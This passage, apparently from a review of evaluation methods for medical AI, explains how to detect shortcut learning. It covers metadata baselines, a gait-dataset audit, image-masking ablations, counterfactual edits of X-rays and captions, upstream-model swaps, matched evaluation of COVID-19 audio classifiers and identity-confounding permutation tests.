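A metadata-only baseline predicts the disease from recorded facts such as age, sex or hospital. If it performs almost as well as the full pipeline, the pipeline's score is not good evidence that it detects the disease. But even equal scores do not show that the two models use the same information, so it is more informative to combine their inputs. If footwear alone gives an AUROC of 0.70 and adding the detected minutes leaves it at 0.70, the minutes do not improve the prediction.

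When an embedding already contains metadata such as age, adding the metadata as inputs may barely improve a prediction, even if the prediction depends on them. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) presents SensorFM, a pretrained network whose embeddings predict age with a correlation of 0.92. The embeddings predicted disability with an AUROC of 0.753, and adding demographic variables raised this only to 0.758. This small gain does not show that age was unimportant, because the embeddings already contained most of the information about it. It is better to compare the embeddings with demographics alone, which reached 0.600.

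Adding other features to demographics sometimes improves prediction only slightly. In *Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Health Age Using Wearables and Blood Biomarkers* (2026), demographics alone predicted a cholesterol ratio with an AUROC of 0.665, and adding wearable features changed the results little.

### The 2026 gait audit

The most thorough use of these tests on a movement dataset is *Demographic Shortcuts Account for Most of the Apparent Accuracy* (Wang, Xia and Zhang, 2026). It examines a widely used public database of five-minute walks recorded with force sensors under the feet. After quality checks, 63 people remained: 16 healthy controls, 15 with Parkinson's disease, 19 with Huntington's disease and 13 with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder that causes involuntary movements, and ALS destroys the nerve cells that control muscles.

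The groups differed in age and walking speed as well as diagnosis. The median age was 35 among the controls, 47 in Huntington's disease, 62 in ALS and 68 in Parkinson's disease. Median walking speed ranged from 1.33 metres per second in the controls to 0.98 in Parkinson's disease.

Software turned each walk into 37 features. Nine were average timings that depend directly on walking speed, such as how long a stride takes. The others described how much the steps varied, how the rhythm changed over time and how the left and right feet differed. A random forest predicted each person's diagnosis after training on the other 62 people. The researchers calculated an AUROC for each group against the other three and averaged the four values.

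The result was 0.832 (95% confidence interval 0.759 to 0.904). None of 1,000 models trained on randomly shuffled diagnoses exceeded 0.666, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result. A model relying on a shortcut would also pass this test, because shuffling the diagnoses freely breaks their link with age.

The researchers then trained models without any data from the foot sensors. Age alone reached 0.697, walking speed alone 0.699, and the two together 0.743. Age, sex, height, weight and body mass index together reached 0.812 with logistic regression, whereas a random forest had reached only 0.751 with the same variables. Using the random forest as the baseline would have made the gait model look better by comparison.

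Removing the nine timing features and retraining lowered the gait model's AUROC from 0.832 to 0.755. Adjusting all 37 features for age and walking speed gave an AUROC of 0.756. The table shows the results for each group.

| Group | All gait features | Adjusted for age and speed | Without timing features | Five body and demographic variables | Without timing features, ages matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
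| Controls | 0.927 | 0.727 | 0.895 | 0.775 | 0.796 |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.699 | 0.679 | 0.629 | 0.864 | 0.469 |
| Huntington's disease | 0.812 | 0.804 | 0.768 | 0.672 | 0.789 |
| ALS | 0.891 | 0.815 | 0.726 | 0.935 | 0.286 |
| Average | 0.832 | 0.756 | 0.755 | 0.812 | 0.585 |

The last column comes from 28 people, seven per group, whom the researchers chose so that the groups had similar ages. Among these 28 people, the AUROC was 0.585 for the model without timing features and 0.791 for the model with all 37 features.

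Some of the fall from 0.755 to 0.585 in the model without timing features probably comes from having fewer people to train on. When Wang and colleagues trained the full gait model on smaller samples of the original 63 people, it averaged 0.731 with 25 people and 0.777 with 34, so its 0.791 in the age-matched group is no worse than we would expect for a sample of that size. If the model without timing features loses as much from a smaller sample, that would account for about half of its fall. The rest is uncertain because the confidence interval for 0.585 runs from 0.443 to 0.715.

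Matching on age also leaves differences in walking speed, which the timing features can reflect. Parkinson's disease and ALS both slow people down, so it is questionable to call walking speed a demographic shortcut, as the audit's title implies. A model that relies on slowness may still confuse one illness with another. In the most confident error in the audit, the model gave a slow walker with Parkinson's disease a 73% probability of ALS, mainly because of long stride and stance times.

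The strongest baseline, the five-variable model, may also be using errors in the data. The database lists 14 of the 16 controls as women but gives the controls a median height of 1.83 metres, so some of the sexes or heights are probably wrong. If such errors are more common in some groups than in others, the model's result of 0.812 could partly reflect them.

### Huntington's disease and the second cohort

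Huntington's disease was the exception. Adjusting for age and speed lowered its AUROC only from 0.812 to 0.804, and the model without timing features did as well after age matching as before. The most important features described irregular steps, which fits the disease's involuntary movements. The five-variable baseline was weak for this group, perhaps partly because their ages fell between those of the controls and the other patients. The Huntington's result is the audit's best evidence of a disease signal, but it rests on 19 people and no outside group has yet confirmed it.

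Wang and colleagues repeated the audit on 110 people from another public database, 63 with Parkinson's disease and 47 controls. The median ages were closer (67 and 63), but the patients still walked more slowly (1.08 versus 1.25 metres per second). The gait model had an AUROC of 0.828. Age alone reached 0.545 and the five variables 0.465, so neither could explain the result. Walking speed alone reached 0.746.

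Removing the timing features from this model lowered its performance by only 0.003, but adjusting every feature for age and walking speed lowered it by 0.087. Removing the timings probably left other features that revealed speed, because all 12 features that measure how much steps vary were also correlated with it in the original data. The small drop therefore doesn't show that speed was unimportant.

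The researchers also trained a model on the Parkinson's patients and controls from the original database and tested it on the new one, where it reached 0.793. Age predicted so little in the new database that a model that had learned only to recognise age could not have reached this score. The model may have learned to recognise slowness, which could be a useful sign of Parkinson's disease, but detecting it would not require 37 features and a sensor in each shoe.

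### A non-significant difference is not equality

The gait model's lead over the five variables in the original database was 0.020 (p = 0.70). The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.086 to 0.120, so the gait model could be considerably worse or considerably better, and the result does not show that the two are equally good. In the second database, its lead over walking speed was 0.082, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.189. This difference was not statistically significant either, but most of the interval is above zero, where the gait model is better.

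To show that two models are practically equal, researchers would choose a difference too small to matter, such as 0.05, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between -0.05 and 0.05. The interval for the original database is too wide to fit, since it extends about 0.10 on either side of the estimate. Halving its width would take about four times as many people, or roughly 250.

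Retraining the same model with different random settings is a poor way to measure this uncertainty. For the neural networks in the audit, such changes typically moved the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03, while testing on different people moved it by 0.06 to 0.10. Even the published confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the researchers resampled the predictions without retraining the models.

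### X-rays without lungs and eyes without the optic disc

In imaging, an ablation can remove the part of the picture where the disease should be visible. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) did this in *Mask of truth* with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and 1,345 retinal photographs from Chákṣu, an Indian collection.

They trained networks on five versions of each dataset: the full image, the image with the lungs or optic disc blacked out, the image with a rectangle around them blacked out, only the lungs or disc, and only the rectangle. They trained the chest networks to detect five findings and the eye networks to detect glaucoma.

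When the training and test images had the same masking, the AUROC for fluid around the lungs was between 0.85 and 0.93 for all five versions. Even with the whole rectangle around the lungs missing, the lowest AUROC for any finding was 0.74, for pneumonia. A metadata baseline that used birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam did worse:

| Finding | AUROC from metadata alone |
|---|---|
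| Collapsed lung tissue | 0.71 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.77 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.72 |
| Pneumonia | 0.60 |
| Air trapped around a lung | 0.70 |

The masked images therefore contained more useful information than these three facts. Some of the extra information may have come from medical devices. A map of one network's decisions on full images highlighted a pacemaker as a sign of an enlarged heart. Some may also have been disease signal, since blacking out only the lungs leaves the heart visible, and fluid can extend beyond the lung outline.

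Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to label 75 images, to test whether a person could still make the diagnosis. The images without lungs contained 35 instances of the five findings, and the resident found two, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible. The networks' success therefore probably didn't depend on obvious signs of disease. They could still have used subtle signs that the resident missed, because they had trained on thousands of masked images and the resident had not. The resident also didn't have the beam direction and found even some full images difficult.

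Networks trained on full X-rays did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it appears, because the networks were not retrained on the altered images. The lung-only images may also have differed more from the training images, since their embeddings were less similar to those of full X-rays (0.76, compared with 0.90 for images without lungs).

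The glaucoma results were closer to what we would expect from a model that uses the relevant part of the eye. The AUROC was 0.68 with full photographs and 0.78 with only the optic disc. It fell to 0.58 when the disc was removed and to 0.44 when the whole rectangle around the disc was removed. Each network was trained and tested on the same kind of image, so unfamiliar masking cannot explain the fall.

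### When the mask reveals the diagnosis

The AUROC of 0.78 may partly reflect the size of the optic disc, which is clearly visible in an image cut out along the disc's edge. Doctors look for glaucoma in the size of the hollow relative to the disc, and disc size alone is not a sign of the disease. Sourget and colleagues therefore enlarged the cut-outs slightly for the glaucoma images and left the healthy ones unchanged. The AUROC rose to 1.0, so the network had apparently learned to treat a larger visible area as a sign of glaucoma. The larger cut-outs also show slightly more tissue, but this is unlikely to explain a perfect score.

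A mask can reveal a label even if it removes every useful pixel. Suppose a network has to decide whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. Blacking out the object leaves a hole on the same side, and the network can use the hole instead. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, express this in terms of mutual information. If Y is the label, M the mask and X′ the masked image, then

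I(Y;X′) = I(Y;X′|M) + I(Y;M) − I(Y;M|X′).

The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels provide once the mask is known, which is what the ablation should measure. The second is the information the mask provides by itself. The third offsets part of the second if the mask is hard to recognise in the image. With solid black masking, a network can usually identify the masked pixels exactly, in which case the third term is zero and the whole second term counts towards the result.

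Rong and colleagues measured the effect on small photographs of ten kinds of object. A network given only the masks was almost 80% accurate, compared with 85% for full images. The masks covered the pixels that had mattered most to another network, so they probably revealed more than an organ outline would. Filling the masked areas with a blend of the neighbouring pixels and a little noise made the masks much harder to detect.

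Another control keeps the masked area the same size but changes its shape. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, cut each mask into four pieces and moved them to opposite corners. Ordinary masks revealed the outline of distinctively shaped objects, such as sunglasses, and this clue could make the network seem to rely on the background more than it did. A mask's colour can have the opposite effect. With black masks, the network often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse, which could make the background seem less useful than it was.

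The risk is greater if the masking stage is trained together with the disease model. *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* (2019) describes a network that chose which parts of a picture to pass to a digit classifier, where each picture also contained four plain rectangles. The masking network learned to indicate the digit by its choice of rectangles, and the classifier was about 99% accurate while often receiving almost no pixels from the digit itself. Randomly altering the masks during training made this signal unreliable, and the network then selected mostly parts of the digits.

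When the lungs are blanked out of a chest X-ray, the space between the two holes shows roughly how wide the heart is. A network could detect an enlarged heart from that space alone. This would be a disease signal, but errors in the automatic outlines could add a shortcut, as with skull-stripping. Training a disease model on only the black-and-white outlines would show how much they reveal in total.

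## What can counterfactual tests show?

An ablation removes information from a pipeline, whereas a counterfactual test replaces it with a different value. Researchers change one suspected attribute of a case, such as the scanner, keep the disease the same, and compare the predictions before and after. The simplest measure is the flip rate, or change rate:

flip rate = (cases whose yes-or-no prediction changes) / (all cases tested).

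The flip rate depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, a change in predicted probability from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a flip but a change from 0.05 to 0.45 does not, so it helps to report the average change in probability too. The direction of the change can also help identify its cause. If a model has learned to associate one scanner with the disease, switching to that scanner should push predictions towards a positive result, while unfamiliar image quality could push them either way.

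A counterfactual explanation is a related tool in which a program searches for a small change to an image that flips the prediction, and a person then judges whether the change is relevant. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the example of a network that detects smiles. A change to the mouth would be relevant, while a change elsewhere might indicate a shortcut.

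### Three places to intervene

In a pipeline, researchers can change the raw data, the upstream output or the upstream model. In the slippers example, everyone walks for 60 minutes, but the detector reports 54 minutes for people in shoes and 36 for people in slippers. Suppose the disease model flags anyone with fewer than 45 minutes.

Researchers change the raw data by recording everyone again in the other footwear. Each total switches between 36 and 54, so every prediction flips even though nobody's health has changed. This tests the whole pipeline, and comparing the upstream outputs from the two recordings shows where the dependence arises. If the upstream output stays the same, that stage has filtered out the attribute. If the output changes but the prediction does not, the disease model makes little use of the difference.

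Researchers can change the upstream output by keeping the recording and manually replacing the walking-time total of 36 with 54. Removing words from dementia transcripts similarly changed the language model's input. The prediction flips again. This test isolates the disease model's response to walking time, but the result would be the same if the disease had caused the low total.

To change the upstream model, researchers run the more accurate detector from earlier on the original recordings. It reports 59.4 minutes for shoes and 58.8 for slippers, so the prediction for everyone in slippers flips from ill to healthy. These people make up half of the cases and 10% of the controls, so 30% of all predictions flip if the two groups are equally large. Only the detector has changed, so the first detector's errors must have determined those predictions. Yet the AUROC stays at 0.70. If the developers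 retrain the disease model, its cutoff can move to between 58.8 and 59.4, which restores the original predictions. A swap is therefore worth testing with both the old disease model and a retrained one.

### Scanning the same tissue twice

The most convincing way to change the raw data is to collect them again. For example, pathologists can scan the same glass slide on several scanners without changing the tissue. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) points out that comparing such scans involves less biological confounding than comparing unrelated groups of patients.

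*Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) compares the cancer grades that three models assigned to the same slides scanned on three devices. Agreement between scanners averaged between 0.905 and 0.956, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Most slides received the same grade every time, and most of the others differed by one grade.

In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025), researchers scanned 323 specimens on six devices and predicted whether each tumour had a mutation in the EGFR gene, which laboratory tests had already established. With two widely used networks, the predictions' coefficient of variation across scanners was about 0.4. Each specimen's mutation status was the same in every scan, so the scanners caused the variation. To show that a model also used the scanner as a shortcut, researchers would need to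 know that scanner and mutation status were correlated in its training data.

### Changing the view of a chest X-ray

Repeating an X-ray only to test a model would expose the patient to more radiation, so researchers generate the second image instead. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that detect fluid around the lungs relied on the direction of the X-ray beam. The beam passes from back to front in the PA view, usually taken with the patient standing, and from front to back in the AP view, often used for patients too ill to stand.

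Their generator, RadCF, learned from 223,414 X-rays in the CheXpert collection, and they then adapted it to a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It takes four recorded facts into account: view, sex, age and whether fluid is present. It changes the view in three steps:

1. Convert the X-ray into a compact code and then, using the four recorded facts, into a set of noise-like numbers. These stand for everything else about the image, such as the patient's individual anatomy.
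2. Change the recorded view and leave the other three facts as they are.
3. Run the conversion backwards with the new view to produce the edited X-ray.

Xing and colleagues selected ten training sets from the NIH images to create shortcuts of known strength. They varied the chance that an image with fluid would be a PA image, from 0.50 in the first set to 0.95 in the last. They trained a classifier on each set and compared its predictions for real test images and their edited versions.

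The flip rate rose from 11% at the weakest setting to 47% at the strongest. Mirroring the images, shifting them slightly or changing their colours had about the same effect at every setting, so the classifiers had not become more sensitive to alterations in general. Traces left by the generator cannot easily explain the rise either, because the same generator edited the images for all ten settings.

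A second experiment used three of the settings and also tested edited images as a remedy. Xing and colleagues added edited X-rays to the training data, with the view switched so that each patient's anatomy appeared in both views with the same diagnosis.

| Setting | Images with fluid, AP | Images with fluid, PA | Flip rate, ordinary training | Flip rate, edited images added | AUROC on real images, ordinary training | AUROC on real images, edited images added |
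|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9.9% | 17.9% | 7.0% | 8.5% | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 3.8% | 39.7% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 81.0% | 59.3% | 11.5% | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The middle row is the best evidence that counterfactual tests can reveal what ordinary scores don't. With ordinary training, the AUROC was only 0.02 lower than in the first row, but the flip rate was more than three times as high. At the strongest setting, the AUROC fell clearly. The test images there were probably less biased than the training images, since the view alone would have predicted fluid with an AUROC of 0.96 in the training mix. A developer who had only one model, with an AUROC of 0.70, still couldn't tell whether the task was hard or the model had learned a shortcut.

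Adding edited images kept the flip rate close to its starting level. Duplicating the rarer combinations of view and diagnosis was less effective, with a flip rate of 46.8% at the strongest setting. However, the edited images hardly changed the AUROC on real X-rays, so the classifiers relied less on the view without becoming clearly better at detecting fluid. Xing and colleagues used one version of RadCF for training and another for testing, so that a classifier could not pass by learning one generator's artifacts. But the two versions are closely related and may leave some of the same artifacts.

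### Editing captions

Text is easier to edit because changing a caption doesn't alter the image or the disease it shows. In *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts*, Nataraj, Das and colleagues (2026) studied models that outline a lesion using an image and a caption such as "one small pink circle polyp, located in right of the image". The caption stands in for the output of an earlier model stage.

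In the colonoscopy and breast ultrasound datasets, a program had calculated the size word from the correct outline, which the model has to find and which nobody in a clinic has in advance. A lesion was "small" if it covered less than 8% of the image, "medium" from 8% up to 30%, and "large" at 30% or more. In the chest X-ray dataset, annotators had listed the affected lung zones and checked them against the outlines.

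The researchers first tested two published models with the original captions and with the uninformative caption "a medical image". The Dice score was 9 to 25 percentage points higher with the original captions. The researchers then edited one part of the caption at a time. The table shows the results of editing the size word in colonoscopy captions.

| Kind of caption | Edit | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
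| Ablated | Delete the size word | "one pink circle polyp, located in right of the image" | Lost 52% to 77% of the gain |
| Isolated | Delete every descriptive word except the size word | "small polyp" | Kept 84% to 98% of the gain |
| Forced | Replace the size word | "one large pink circle polyp, located in right of the image" | The average outlined area roughly doubled from "small" to "medium", and again to "large" |

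On one test set, the Dice score was 90.2 with the original caption and 81.0 with an uninformative one. It was about 89.0 with the size word alone and about 85.4 with everything except the size word. Deleting the size word therefore lowered the score by about 4.8 points, although the word alone raised it by about 8.0 points over the uninformative caption. The drop was smaller because other parts of the caption partly repeated the size information.

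Further edits showed that the models did not need a medical description. Calling the polyp a "rock" did not hurt performance, but a caption built around the made-up word "zlorb" recovered only 1.55 of the 14.02 points that captions added on average. In chest X-rays, the list of lung zones alone kept 88% to 91% of the gain from captions. In breast ultrasound, the size word alone kept only 31%, because nearly half of the lesion captions also stated whether the lesion was benign or malignant, and the model used that too.

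Shortened captions are unfamiliar to a model trained on full ones, so Nataraj and colleagues also retrained one of the models on edited captions. In colonoscopy, models trained without the size word were unaffected when the researchers later forced it to change, and they kept 37% of the gain. Models trained with only the size word kept 90%, although this figure varied considerably between training runs. The models had therefore learned from the training captions to depend on size.

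This dependence made the models worse at using the image. When the researchers withheld the caption, models trained on the original captions scored lower than models trained without the size word, by 2.4 points in colonoscopy and 8.4 points in breast ultrasound. In chest X-rays, where the researchers had removed the lung zones from the training captions instead, the difference was 11.3 points.

A simple regression could detect the leak without a segmentation model. Using only the words of the captions, it explained 54% to 77% of the variation in lesion size in six of the seven test sets. It explained only 24% in the seventh because nearly every caption contained the word "small", yet the segmentation model still relied on that word. A low regression score therefore does not prove that captions are safe to use.

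### Swapping the upstream model

FreeSurfer and FastSurfer are programs that measure brain regions on MRI scans, and FastSurfer uses a neural network. In *A Scientific Claim Stability Framework for Evaluating MRI Morphometry Pipelines*, Can, Tran and colleagues (2026) compared the two programs on the same scans from ADNI, the Alzheimer's study described earlier. For each region, they calculated how strongly its volume was related to diagnosis, cognitive test scores or age.

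In eight such comparisons, the programs ranked the regions similarly, with a median correlation of 0.90. The researchers also listed the regions with the strongest relations for each program, but a median of only 10% of the regions on either list appeared on both. The direction of the relation agreed in only 55% of the listed regions.

A uniform shift can produce this combination. Suppose the relations in three regions are −3, −1 and 1 with one program, and −1, 1 and 3 with the other. The regions keep the same order, but the strongest relation moves from the first region to the third, and the relation in the middle region changes from negative to positive.

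Scanners may have contributed to such a shift. Among people with complete scanner records, the lists overlapped by 19%. The overlap rose to 51% after Can and colleagues adjusted for the scanner's magnetic field strength and each person's enrollment group, and the directions then agreed completely in the typical comparison. The two programs may therefore respond differently to the same scanner, and this kind of differential error could give a disease model a shortcut.

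Can and colleagues also built simple scores from one program's volumes and applied them unchanged to the other program's volumes. The median AUROC for yes-or-no targets was 0.56. It was 0.72 when they kept the program the same and applied scores from ADNI to an Australian study, so changing the software appears to have reduced performance more than changing the participants.

Some disagreement would occur even if the program stayed the same. *Uncertain but Useful* (2025) reports that retraining FastSurfer with different random settings changes its measurements. A swap test therefore needs a baseline flip rate, measured between separately trained copies of the same upstream model. Only a flip rate above this baseline points to a difference between the two swapped models.

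A counterfactual test can also change the rule that an upstream stage uses to select data. Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology*, retraining a model under each rule to detect tumours from 4,000 small tiles per microscope slide. Choosing tiles with less empty background, instead of choosing them at random, raised the AUROC from 0.758 to 0.839. This does not show that the random-tile model used a shortcut, because the new rule also allowed more tissue into the 4,000 tiles.

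To find out what an existing model used, Parreño Centeno and colleagues removed mostly blank tiles and reran the model without retraining it. Some slides contained scanner marks, but the researchers chose which tiles to remove by their estimated background, so they interpret the test as measuring dependence on blank-looking tiles, not on scanner marks.

Overall accuracy can hide the effect of a swap. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) explains that changing a processing step may have almost no effect on average but shift the results for one class. For example, when Kang and colleagues tested automatic transcripts, accuracy did not change, but nearly all the flips were towards Alzheimer's disease. Counting flips separately for patients and controls would reveal such a shift.

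### Does the disease stay fixed?

Every counterfactual test assumes that the change affects only the suspected attribute. This is hard to guarantee with generated images. *Beyond Target Scores* (2026) argues that edited medical images are not true causal counterfactuals, because changing how a finding looks is not the same as changing a patient's disease, and because the edited image may combine findings that no real patient would have.

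An independent reading of an edited image can show whether the edit altered the disease. Xing and colleagues used separate classifiers, whose readings for fluid matched the original status in 73% of images after a change of view, compared with 81% after a change of sex and 83% after a change of age. Some of the mismatches after view edits probably come from the classifiers, since the researchers used a different one for each view and neither was perfect. But the edits may also have altered signs of fluid in some images, and a flipped prediction in one of those would not be evidence of a shortcut.

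The result of a counterfactual test also depends on who or what reads the edited images. When Xing and colleagues added or removed fluid, six public classifiers each judged between 32% and 47% of the same edits successful. Another generator, which had learned from classifiers' feedback, passed the study's main fluid test 99% of the time, but its images were much less realistic. Several readers, including a radiologist who does not know which images are edited, would check the edits better than one classifier.

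Another response is to confine the edit to the relevant part of the image, as *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) proposes. This suits a pacemaker or a printed label, but not the imaging view or the patient's age, which affect the whole image.

Unrealistic images can flip predictions simply because they are unfamiliar. Radiologists rated the edited X-rays in *RoentMod* (2025) as highly realistic, but they saw no real images for comparison, so their ratings may be too generous. Running an image through the generator without changing any attribute is a useful control. If predictions flip as often as they do after an attribute is edited, the generator is the likely cause. Testing a second disease model, trained on data without the suspected association, also helps show whether the generator is causing the flips.

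A test that finds no flips also needs checking, because the edit may have failed. Separate classifiers confirmed nearly all of Xing and colleagues' view changes, but only 73% of their attempts to add or remove a medical device.

The causal model behind the generator can also be wrong. RadCF's noise-like numbers should contain no information about the four recorded facts, but in one version a simple probe could still identify the view from these numbers with an AUROC of 0.97. The method also assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both the recorded facts and the image. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is probably false in real data and cannot be tested with X-rays and labels alone.

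Age raises a more basic problem because nobody can record a 75-year-old at the age of 45 with the same disease, whereas a laboratory can scan a slide twice. Xing and colleagues describe their age edits as questions about appearance, not as actions anyone could take. For a brain scan, even the appearance is uncertain, because both ageing and Alzheimer's disease shrink the brain. To make a patient's brain look younger, a generator has to restore some tissue. If it restores tissue that the disease destroyed, it changes the disease as well as the age, and nobody can tell from one scan how much of the loss each caused. Comparing patients and controls of the same age does not require generating a younger brain.

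## What can stratified and matched evaluation show?

Researchers can also test for a shortcut by comparing people who are alike on the suspected confounder, such as age. In a stratified evaluation, they divide participants into strata, whose members share the same value of the confounder, and measure performance within each one. In a matched evaluation, they choose patients and controls so that the confounder has the same distribution in both groups.

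### Checking both stages

A pipeline needs this check at each stage. In the slippers example, developers would first compare the walking detector's output with video, separately for each combination of diagnosis and footwear. The detector finds 75% of the cases' walking and 87% of the controls'. Among people in the same footwear, it finds the same share for cases and controls, so footwear explains the whole gap. If the detector had missed more of the cases' walking even among people in shoes, either the disease or another confounder could be the cause.

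The developers would then calculate the disease model's AUROC within each stratum. It is 0.50 in both, and only the pairs from different strata raise the overall value to 0.70.

A high AUROC within strata doesn't rule out a shortcut. Suppose a model detects a disease equally well on two scanners but adds 0.2 to every score from one of them. The ranking of people within each scanner stays the same, so each scanner's AUROC does too, but more people on the scanner with raised scores will be above the cutoff for a diagnosis. Researchers should also compare sensitivity (the share of patients the model flags) and specificity (the share of controls it clears) between strata.

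Broad strata can leave some confounding within each stratum, as the broad age groups did in the shuffling test described earlier. *Crowdsourcing digital health measures to predict Parkinson's disease severity*, which describes a competition to detect Parkinson's disease from smartphone data, calculates the AUROC by age band and by sex. It also calculates these AUROCs for a model that uses only demographic data, which shows how much demographics still predict within a band.

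### One disease, two devices

In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) varied the link between device and diagnosis. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound the tissue emits as it absorbs the light. The researchers trained networks on images from two devices of the same model to detect peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries that supply the limbs.

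An upstream stage corrected the images for broken sensors, noise and other differences between the devices. This reduced a measure of how strongly the images depended on the device from 0.440 to 0.189. A network still identified the device from the corrected images with an AUROC of 1.0. With patches of tissue three millimetres square, it reached 0.98, as long as it had the images from all the laser's wavelengths.

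The researchers measured the link between device and diagnosis with the phi coefficient, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 or −1 if one determines the other. In a study with equal numbers of patients and controls and equal use of both devices, a phi of −0.5 means one device was used for 75% of the patients and 25% of the controls.

A network trained with a link of −0.5 had a high AUROC when the link in the test data was at least as strong, but its AUROC fell steadily as the link weakened and then reversed. It also flagged too many people on one device and too few on the other. A network trained without the link performed about equally well on all the test sets and on both devices. When the link in training was as strong as possible, the networks' predictions depended only on the device.

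### Matching and its cost

The simplest kind of matching pairs each patient with a control of the same sex and similar age, and discards everyone without a match. This can remove most of a study's participants. Those who remain may also be unrepresentative, because the oldest patients and the youngest controls are the hardest to match.

By July 2022, 93 papers had reported that AI could detect COVID-19 from sounds such as coughs and speech. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson et al., 2024) tested this with recordings from 67,842 people in Britain who had all taken a laboratory test. Many had taken the test because they felt ill, so 96% of the infected participants had symptoms, compared with 27% of the uninfected. The presence of symptoms alone predicted infection with an AUROC of 0.85.

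The researchers matched infected and uninfected people on age, gender and reported symptoms. The table gives the results for their best network, which used recordings of a spoken sentence.

| Test set | People tested | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 10,177 | 0.846 |
| Includes demographic groups absent from training | 11,121 | 0.800 |
| Recorded later than the training data | 30,824 | 0.818 |
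| Matched | 1,814 | 0.619 |
| Recorded later and matched | 4,196 | 0.621 |

The network in the first row had more than twice as much training data as the network in the other rows, so the fairest comparison is between 0.800 and 0.619. Matching kept 16% of the 11,121 people in the test set. The 95% confidence interval for the matched result, 0.594 to 0.644, is about three times as wide as the interval for the random split. Matching the training data as well cut the training set from 25,897 people to 5,198, but the matched result barely changed, from 0.619 to 0.635.

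COVID-19 causes coughs, so matching on symptoms removes some disease signal along with the effect of recruitment, and the matched AUROC does not estimate how well the network would work in practice. Coppock and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to know what audio could add to a questionnaire. They also built a test set that resembled the general population, in which 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. On that set, the AUROC was 0.733 for audio, 0.757 for a model that used symptoms and demographic data, and 0.787 for the two combined. Audio therefore added a little information to symptoms and demographic data, but on its own it performed no better than they did.

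Matching also leaves other confounders in place. *Artificial Intelligence‐Based Urine Volatomic Assay for Multi‐Cancer Detection* evaluates a cancer test on patients with a median age of 59 and controls with a median age of 40. In the 222 people left after matching on age, age alone had an AUROC of 0.519 and the cancer test had 0.994. Age therefore can't explain the result, but the paper acknowledges that differences between the participating sites still might.

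### Recognising the person

Wearables and phones often record the same person many times. If developers split the recordings at random, most people will have recordings in both the training and the test data. A model can then match a test recording to a person in the training data and output that person's diagnosis. This problem is called identity confounding, and it inflated the accuracy of Albert and colleagues' activity classifier, described earlier. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) cites a review in which 28 of 62 papers had split their data this way.

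They developed a permutation test to measure the problem:

1. Split the recordings at random, so that people have recordings in both the training and the test data.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses between people, giving all of one person's recordings the same new label.
3. Train a classifier on the shuffled labels and calculate its AUROC on the test recordings, using the same shuffled labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times to obtain a distribution of AUROCs.
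5. Compare this distribution with the AUROC for the true diagnoses.

The shuffled labels contain no information about the disease, so a distribution centred well above 0.5 means that the classifier identifies individual people. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the true diagnoses. If it is small, the classifier has also learned something that distinguishes patients from controls.

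The researchers applied the test to mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. They chose 11 men with the disease and 11 without, matched on age, each of whom had made at least 100 voice recordings. An upstream program had reduced each recording to 13 features. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017) reports an AUROC of 0.952 with the true diagnoses and typically 0.954 with shuffled ones (p = 0.58). The classifier seemed excellent at detecting Parkinson's disease, but it separated two random groups of the same men just as well.

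In a second task, the participants tapped the screen quickly. The classifier again recognised individuals, but it performed better with the true diagnoses than with nearly all the shuffled ones (p = 0.014). When the researchers kept all of each person's recordings in either the training set or the test set, the p-value was 0.055 for tapping and 0.72 for voice. The voice classifier still failed to detect the disease when it was trained on 120 people.

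Some researchers defend random splits, arguing that people vary so much that a model may do badly on new people because it was trained on too few people. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found signs of this in the tapping data, but a lack of training data cannot explain an AUROC of 0.95 for random labels.

A larger study makes each person harder to recognise but does not solve the problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Your Medical Time Series Classification?*, repeated the shuffling with electrical recordings of the brain and heart. In a dementia dataset of 88 people, the F1 score was 97.6% with the true diagnoses and 97.1% with shuffled ones. In a heart dataset of 17,596 people, shuffling reduced the score from 88.0% to 71.2%, which was still higher than the 60.0% the same network achieved with true diagnoses on new people.

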